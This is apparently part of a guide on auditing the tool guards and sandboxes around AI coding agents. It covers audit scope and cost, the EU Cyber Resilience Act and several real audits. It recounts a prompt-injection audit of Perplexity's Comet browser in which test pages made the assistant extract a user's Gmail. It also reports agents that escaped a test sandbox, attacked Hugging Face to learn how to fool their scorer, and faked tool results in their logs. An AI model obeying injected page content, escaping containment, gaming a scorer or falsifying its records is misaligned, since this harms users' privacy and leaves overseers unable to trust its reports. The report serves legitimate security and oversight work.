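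Most of the 18 findings came from reading the code. The researchers also wrote three fuzzing programs for entry points that nobody had fuzzed, and ran static analysis with their own rules. At the end, they had an AI model search the code for anything they had overlooked.

The one critical finding was a single line with reversed logic, which made a security check accept mismatched session identifiers. Over a third of the findings were in a Windows service that runs with the highest privileges and takes messages from ordinary users. Heuse attributes the result to the threat model and the team's mixed backgrounds, since two of the four team members paid close attention to the Windows code. SRLabs has a stake in this explanation, but the pattern matches Anthropic's experience with custom code.

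An audit of a tool guard probably needs more testing than this one did. Reading the code is better for finding a missing check or reversed logic, but it is hard to predict from reading the guard's parser alone where it will interpret a command differently from a real shell.

Clients should also ask how the auditors use AI. OSTIF's operations manager announced a policy on this for July 2026 (Woeste, 2026). If a firm mostly passes on a model's findings, its report may add little to a self-review the maintainers did with a similar model.

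### From a finding to a published report

Auditors usually rate each finding by severity. Trail of Bits adds a separate score for difficulty, meaning how hard the flaw is to reach. Trail of Bits' *Every part of the report does a job* explains that a medium-severity flaw that is easy to exploit can rank above a critical one that is very hard to exploit. For a tool guard, the auditors should score difficulty as if the agent were already following the attacker's instructions. Otherwise, the same flaw will look harmless with a model that resists prompt injection well and serious with one that doesn't.

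Auditors should report serious findings immediately rather than hold them for the final report. Heuse's team did this, and OpenVPN fixed the critical flaw within days. The developers had fixed 14 of the 18 findings by the end of the engagement. Trail of Bits recommends a short-term and a long-term fix for each finding. If a guard misreads one form of command, the short-term fix might correct the parsing of that form, and the long-term fix might refuse every command the guard can't fully parse.

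In the fix review, the auditors check that each repair works and causes no new problem. 0xMacro's *After the Audit* describes how one firm that audits blockchain programs arranges this. The firm asks for the repairs within two weeks, in a separate branch that contains nothing else. Its price includes up to one day of fix review for each week of the audit. A separate branch would also help with the large changes that agents tend to make.

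Publication normally comes last, so that users can install the fixes before attackers read about the flaws. The Open Technology Fund, which pays for audits of internet-freedom software, publishes findings after allowing time for fixes, according to the fund's *Security Lab*. Trail of Bits lets the client decide whether to publish.

### What an audit costs

Price information is scarce, partly because some auditors keep their hours and fees confidential, as the Open Technology Fund noted in an older post. The best figures come from funders. *Improving Security Posture of Critical Open Source Projects* (Montazery, 2024) puts the average cost of an OSTIF engagement at about $74,000.

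Audits in later programmes cost a similar amount or somewhat less. OSTIF (2026) reports $642,000 for the Sovereign Tech Agency's audits in 2024 and 2025, an average of about $71,000 across nine engagements. OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026) covers projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, such as Kubernetes. That programme spent over $500,000 on 13 audits, some of them unfinished, an average of at least $38,000. These averages combine very different jobs, including some that consisted mostly of building test tools.

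Montazery said in a 2026 talk that OSTIF's auditors had spent over 20,000 hours on close to 200 projects. That averages about 100 hours per project, or two and a half weeks of work for one person. Preparation adds a little time. Sigma Prime, for example, allows one to three business days for scoping.

### A two-week audit of the invented guard

Suppose a funder pays two auditors to spend two weeks (20 person-days) on the invented guard. The funder and the maintainers agree that the audit will cover version 1.4 at a specific commit, running on Linux with the Bash shell, one named coding agent and the default rules.

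| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Complete the threat model with the maintainers and set up test machines | 2 |
| Read the 1,500 lines of enforcement code closely | 5 |
| Read the other 4,500 lines quickly, looking for decisions that belong in the enforcement code | 2 |
| List the agent's routes to each harmful effect and test whether the guard covers them | 3 |
| Run generated commands through the guard's parser and through Bash | 2 |
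| Test startup, settings, the approval dialogue and forced errors | 2 |
| Check the default rules and measure what the existing tests catch | 2 |
| Write the report and go through it with the maintainers | 2 |

The plan excludes macOS, Windows, other shells, the coding agent and its model, the Linux kernel, user-written rules, and the source code of third-party packages. The auditors do check who publishes those packages and which versions the guard installs. If the maintainers are still working on a sandbox or an egress proxy, those need their own audit. The auditors return about two weeks after delivering the report and spend two more days reviewing the fixes.

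The summary of the finished report could read:

Two auditors spent 20 person-days examining version 1.4 on Linux with Bash and the default rules. They found eight flaws, two of them serious. The maintainers fixed seven in version 1.4.1, and the auditors confirmed the fixes. One minor flaw remains open. The auditors did not examine other systems, users' own rules or the coding agent.

The maintainers may quote this, but they may not shorten it to "independently audited and secure" or apply it to version 1.5 or to macOS. They also may not claim that the guard stops prompt injection, because the auditors assumed that injections would succeed and tested what the agent could do afterwards.

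### Checking coverage with the OWASP list

A standard list helps auditors notice whole areas they have forgotten. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten kinds of risk for AI agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. After drafting their plan, the auditors of the invented guard could write down how the plan deals with each entry.

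| OWASP entry | Treatment in the two-week audit |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Assumed to succeed |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Tested, as the guard's main job |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Tested for the guard's own files; the user's accounts left out |
| ASI04 Supply chain | Publishers and versions checked; source code left out |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Tested through the parser and at startup |
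| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Remembered approvals tested; the agent's memory left out |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Not relevant with a single agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Tested only for errors inside the guard |
| ASI09 Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Tested through the approval dialogue |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Assumed, as for ASI01 |

If the first draft set aside no time for the approval dialogue, checking it against ASI09 would probably reveal the gap. The auditors can also copy the "left out" entries into the report's exclusions.

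OWASP calls the list a "clear starting point", but it includes no procedure for finding flaws and no criterion for when to stop looking. One auditor could mark ASI05 as tested after ten minutes and another after a week. The categories describe what can go wrong with an agent, so they cover a guard's own weaknesses, such as a parser that interprets a command differently from the shell, only indirectly. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also designed the entries in response to incidents, so the list covers known kinds of failure better than new ones.

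### The audit of Perplexity's Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Comet's assistant can read web pages, search the browsing history and operate the browser, including on sites where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the auditors used a threat model to decide what to attack.

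The auditors divided the system into two trust zones: the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. They then identified the assistant's tools that move data between the zones. For each path, they could ask whether a stranger's web page might make the assistant send private data along it.

In April 2025, the auditors found four prompt-injection techniques that worked. They used test pages built on these techniques to extract a user's Gmail messages when the user had asked only for a summary of the page. Their advice included keeping outside content separate from the system's own instructions, giving the agent as few permissions as possible, and repeating such tests regularly. Perplexity's security lead said the work had helped the company close these gaps before launch.

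The public account is a blog post that doesn't give the hours spent, the version tested or the results of a fix review. It refers readers to Perplexity for information about the repairs. The post is good evidence of what was wrong in April 2025, but readers can't infer much from it about the current browser.

Outsiders soon found more flaws, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed one in August 2025. Perplexity fixed it, but two months later Brave found a new way to attack the browser through screenshots. Because the audit's scope wasn't published, outsiders can't tell whether the auditors missed these flaws, excluded them from the audit or tested a version without the features involved. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that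 Perplexity has since built a detector, which the April audit can't cover either, and that the company says it catches 91% of prompt injections.

### Why a result ages

OpenVPN had passed two earlier audits, by Quarkslab in 2017 and Trail of Bits in 2023, with mostly minor findings. SRLabs found much more, partly because the code had changed and the weak Windows code was new. But the reversed check dates from May 2022, so it was probably in the code that the 2023 auditors received. A second audit of unchanged code can therefore find something serious.

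An agent's guard can also become less safe without any change to its code. If a user adds a broad allow rule or a plugin, nobody has audited the resulting configuration. If the agent gets a new model, the review of a rule-based guard's code still holds, but success rates measured with the old model no longer apply.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The enforcement code or default rules change | A review of the change by someone who didn't write it, and all recorded tests |
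| The guard supports a new shell, operating system or tool | The search for routes and the parser comparison, for the new part |
| The agent gets a new model | The adversarial tests |
| A model-based guard gets a new model, prompt or threshold | The measurement of both error rates |
| Someone reports a serious flaw that the audit missed | A search for similar flaws everywhere, and a review of the audit's method |
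| Users give the agent more valuable accounts or stop watching it | The threat model, and any tests it now requires |
| The builders replace the parser or rewrite the enforcement code | The whole audit |

Small changes also add up. Suppose the agent changes 60 of the 1,500 enforcement lines each month, or 4%, chosen at random. After n months, the share of lines that are still as the auditors saw them is

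(1 − 0.04)^n,

which is about 61% after one year and 38% after two. The maintainers could plan a full repeat for when the share falls below half, which here would take 17 months. They can get the real figure from the project's history. It measures how much of the code the auditors never saw, not how risky the changes are, and the critical flaw in OpenVPN was only one line.

### Checks between audits

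Good auditors leave behind tests that maintainers can run on every change. Heuse's team moved its fuzzing programs into OpenVPN's repository, repaired older ones that no longer compiled, and made the project's automated build compile all of them. OSTIF reports that an engagement for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, got the fuzzing service working again and expanded its coverage from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines. Trail of Bits gives clients static-analysis rules for the kinds of flaw it found and, for AI systems, adversarial tests as well.

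The maintainers of the invented guard could run the tests for forbidden events on every change and replay their 3,000 recorded tool calls. Every night, a program could compare the guard's parser with Bash on newly generated commands. Another check could warn them when a package they use has a published flaw.

These checks are good at catching known flaws that return, but they can't detect an unlisted route created by a new feature. A simple safeguard is to make the build fail whenever the agent gains a tool that is not on the audited list, so that someone has to decide whether the tool needs a review.

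### How to read a report

A buyer should first compare the version in the report with the one they would install. If they differ, the buyer needs to know what changed and who reviewed it.

Effort in person-weeks is the next thing to look for, because dates can mislead. Trail of Bits' sample report runs from 3 March to 12 May and lists four engineers, which could suggest 40 person-weeks of work, but the cover gives the actual effort as ten.

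An audit's result applies only to the components examined, so exclusions can change what it means. OSTIF's audit of curl, a program for transferring data, produced only two informational findings, but it covered only the components for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. OSTIF's audit of Istio, a networking project, examined only one component.

The buyer should then check the status of each finding. "Risk accepted" means the builders decided to accept a flaw, but their users may not want to. Summaries of repairs can also overstate how much was fixed. OSTIF says projects fixed over 98% of the 231 findings from its 2025 audits, but its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says they fixed all 50 findings of medium or higher severity and only 80% of the other 181, which makes about 84% overall.

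A long list of findings isn't necessarily a bad sign, since it may reflect careful auditors as much as careless builders. An empty list is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a probability p that the guard contains one serious flaw, and the auditors would find such a flaw with probability d. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the flaw is there although they found nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

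If a guard has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and an audit has a 70% chance of finding that flaw when it exists, a report with no critical findings lowers the probability of the flaw to about 23%. If the audit's exclusions cover half of the places where the flaw could be, the chance of finding it falls to 35%, and the same report lowers the probability only to about 39%.

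## Who counts as independent, and when is an outside assessor required?

An audit that finds nothing serious is good evidence only if the auditors could look wherever a flaw might be and publish what they found. That depends on the terms of their work, which a buyer can usually ask about.

### Tests of independence

An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays. Builders pay for most audits of their own software. The results can still be useful, but an auditor who gets much of its income from one client has a reason to go easy on that client. When a foundation pays, as in many of the audits that OSTIF organises, the auditor's next job depends less on pleasing the maintainers.

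Control over the scope can matter more than money. A builder who sets the scope alone can keep auditors away from the weakest component without asking them to hide anything. A buyer should find out whether the auditors could add components or attackers, and whether the builder refused any of their requests. Similarly, auditors who see only the files and logs the builder selected can honestly reach a wrong conclusion.

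The right to publish affects how much a good report proves. Suppose again that a guard has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw and that an audit has a 70% chance of finding it, so that one clean report lowers the probability of the flaw to 23%. Now suppose the builder can keep reports private, hires up to three firms in turn, publishes the first clean report and repairs nothing. If the firms' misses are independent, a flawed guard still gets a clean report with probability

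1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

A sound guard always gets a published clean report, so the probability of a flaw after one is 0.66 / 1.66, or about 40%. Agreeing before the work starts to publish the report, whatever the result, removes this problem.

The last test is whether the assessor sells a competing product or fixes for the flaws it finds. Either can bias the report against the software, because a long list of flaws brings the assessor business.

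### A guard vendor's audit of seven agents

grith's *We Audited the Security of 7 Open-Source AI Agents* rates agents including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Aider on their sandboxes, permissions and handling of untrusted input. grith is preparing to launch a guard that checks an agent's system calls. The article concludes that the missing layer in all seven agents is a check on every system call, which is what grith is building.

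grith chose the criteria itself and could publish whatever it liked, so the right to publish is the only test it clearly passes. It drew on published CVE records, vendors' advisories and other firms' research, and it describes no tests of its own. It also doesn't identify the versions it rated. It lists Cursor as having no sandbox, for example, while Plaskett found in May 2026 that Cursor's desktop version ran with one by default. Without a version number, a reader can't tell whether grith made a mistake or described an older release.

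Judging software by its published flaws also favours software that few people have examined, as it did with libkrun. grith found no published CVEs for Aider, but AgentLens confirmed eight vulnerabilities in it.

The article is still useful because its footnotes let readers check most of the flaws it describes. grith is also right that a container can't stop an agent from doing harm with the access it has inside the container. But the article is best read as marketing, because grith claims that prompt injection can't bypass its own product and the article offers no outside evidence for that.

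### What an attestation covers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published a SOC 2 Type 1 report, titled *System and Organization Controls Report*, on the platform where it runs evaluations. SOC 2 reports, defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, cover how an organisation protects systems that others rely on. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that as of 1 August 2025, METR's description of the platform was accurate and the controls in it were suitably designed.

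One of these controls prevents authors from approving their own changes. The auditor had to judge whether such controls, if followed, would give reasonable assurance that METR could keep its security commitments. A Type 1 report doesn't cover whether people followed the controls over the next few months. That requires a Type 2 report, for which the auditor tests how the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months. Neither type involves searching the code for flaws.

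Insight Assurance's opinion also depends on controls at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, but the auditor did not examine those controls. The report excludes developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. Insight Assurance signed it on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date it covers.

This report is useful to an AI company considering giving METR confidential access to a model. For example, it shows that METR's rules call for quarterly reviews of who has access. If a guard vendor offers a buyer a SOC 2 report, the buyer should check its type, date and exclusions, and ask separately who has read the guard's code.

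### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved when they escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

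| Test | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI, which also set the dates |
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers; no direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the main model involved |
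| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and the investigators could state whether the removals mattered |
| Other interests | METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies |

The investigators acknowledge the last of these. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and they say this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

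Better access changed the report considerably. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of a tool guard could likewise pick log entries at random and ask for the full record behind each.

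The outside report's main addition was a different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI said the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their test, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. If so, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

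The investigators also found agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions, which matters for any audit that relies on an agent's logs. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results, though all the ones the team found were small, obvious experiments.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for containing almost no verbatim model reasoning. The outside report quotes some, but OpenAI limited it to thirty verbatim excerpts, while the private version has over a hundred. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. Prompts and instructions were among the topics of the investigators' seven questions.

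The exclusions matter more to someone who relies on a sandbox. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The public account of why containment failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but a reader would need to know which findings they checked and how.

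The investigators' choice of tool may also have made their review less independent. The three of them had far too much text to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An auditor who uses the model that wrote a guard to search it for flaws has a milder version of this problem.

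A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues see the investigation as an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable. Without OpenAI's invitation, the public would know much less about the agents' motives, but a company that can refuse access can also decide which questions outsiders investigate.

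Public officials have other ways to get information. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A full investigation would also need more than six days. METR thinks one covering root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

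### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require outside assessment for some software products. The Act covers software and connected devices that a business supplies in the EU, even if they are free.

Under Article 32 of the Act, a manufacturer must show that its product meets the Act's security requirements, and for most products it may do the assessment itself. The rules are stricter for "important" products, which the Act divides into two classes. A manufacturer may assess its own class I product if it fully applies a recognised standard or certification scheme that covers the requirements. A class II product needs either an assessment by an outside body or a suitable European certificate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the products in each class.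 Class II includes container runtimes, firewalls and hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines).

Under the Act, the outside body may examine the product's technical design and samples of its critical parts, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system. The second option is closer to a SOC 2 report than to a search for flaws, so an outside assessment isn't necessarily a code audit.

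The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its security requirements and assessments apply only from 11 December 2027, so no vendor of a guard or sandbox needs an outside assessment under it yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities.

The European Union counts software as supplied to the market only when the supply is part of a commercial activity, so the invented open-source guard probably falls outside the Act while its maintainers give it away and earn nothing from it. A business that supplies an open-source product in class I or II may assess it itself if it publishes the technical documentation, an option that the owner of a closed product in class II doesn't have. This exception makes sense if outsiders read the documentation, but publishing it doesn't ensure that they will.

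The Act places lighter duties, such as maintaining a security policy, on stewards, which are organisations that support commercially used open-source projects over the long term. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess open-source software.

A company that builds the invented guard into its own commercial product must check the guard with due care. If it substantially modifies the guard and supplies the new version commercially, it takes on a manufacturer's duties for at least the part it changed.

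### Is a tool guard in a listed class?

The Commission classifies a product by its core function. A news app that contains a browser, for example, doesn't count as a browser. The manufacturer still has to make sure the whole app is secure, including the browser.

The table applies this test to guardrail software that a business supplies commercially. These are interpretations of the Commission's descriptions, not official rulings.

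| Product | Closest category | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Engine that runs small virtual machines | Hypervisors, class II | Listed |
| Container engine | Container runtimes, class II | Listed |
| Sandbox product built on either engine | The same categories | Listed if running isolated machines or containers is its core function |
| Coding agent with a built-in sandbox | None | The sandbox alone doesn't make it listed |
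| Separate egress proxy | Firewalls, class II | Unsettled |
| Tool guard | Privileged access management, class I | Probably not listed, but unsettled |
| Browser with a built-in AI agent | Browsers, class I | Listed by name |

It is unclear whether the egress proxy counts as a firewall. The Commission defines a firewall as something that protects a network or system from unauthorised access by restricting traffic to and from it. The proxy restricts traffic in the same way, but its main purpose is to stop data from leaving.

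The best argument for treating tool guards as listed is that they resemble privileged access management software, which controls and monitors access rights to computer systems. The Commission's wider category covers access by "devices or systems" as well as by people, and an agent could count as a system. But most tool guards check individual commands and don't manage accounts or rights. They also fit poorly under intrusion prevention, which the Commission describes in terms of monitoring network traffic.

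The Commission may add a category to the list if its products mainly perform functions critical to the security of other products, and a tool guard seems to meet that condition. Manufacturers would normally get at least 12 months before the stricter assessment applied. A vendor that doesn't want to wait can choose an outside assessment now, since the Act also allows it for unlisted products.

### Laws about AI developers

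Illinois SB 315 is a different kind of law that deals with audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A vendor's advertising could easily blur the difference between these audits and assessments of a tool guard. Auditing a model's developer doesn't show that another company's guard works, even if the guard uses that model, nor does assessing the guard show how the developer tests its models.

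Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to secure them and report serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These duties begin when a model goes on the market, but OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal and never went on the market. The sandbox it escaped from was also internal, so the Cyber Resilience Act's product rules wouldn't have required an outside assessment of it either.

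### Projects that cannot pay

The two maintainers of the invented guard are unlikely to have $70,000 for an audit, and the law probably doesn't require one, but they can still get some outside review.

An audit paid for by an outside funder comes closest to one the maintainers pay for themselves, because professionals do the work and the maintainers don't choose the auditors alone. But funders have limited money and tend to prefer software that many others depend on. The maintainers of a new guardrail with a few hundred users could wait years for an audit, and they would still have to find time to fix the problems it found.

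The maintainers could offer a bug bounty instead, but a small reward may not attract skilled researchers. Suppose a skilled researcher needs 20 hours to study the guard and has a 10% chance of finding a valid, unreported flaw. With a reward of $500, the expected payment is $50, or $2.50 an hour. To raise that to $100 an hour, the maintainers would have to pay $20,000 per flaw. A bounty also leaves no record of which parts people examined, and two maintainers may struggle to sort valid reports from false ones.

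Contests such as Pwn2Own pay researchers who demonstrate working attacks on products the organisers choose, and the vendors then get the details so they can fix the flaws. These contests attract highly skilled people, but a contestant needs only one route in and has no reason to examine the rest of the product. If nobody breaks a product, it may be because nobody seriously tried. The organisers are also unlikely to choose a guardrail product that few people use.

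The most practical option for the maintainers is probably to exchange reviews with other projects. The developers of another guard already know how parsers and approval rules fail, and the review requires only a week of reading. However, they may have the same blind spots as the maintainers. Competing projects also have a reason to exaggerate each other's flaws, while friendly ones may be lenient in the hope of a good report in return.

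Three projects can reduce that pressure by reviewing in a circle, so that nobody reviews their own reviewer. They should agree beforehand to publish every report and to state in each one the version reviewed, the hours spent and the parts that nobody read. Volunteers may stop when their free week ends, before they reach the most important code, so the maintainers should ask them to start with the 1,500 lines of enforcement code.
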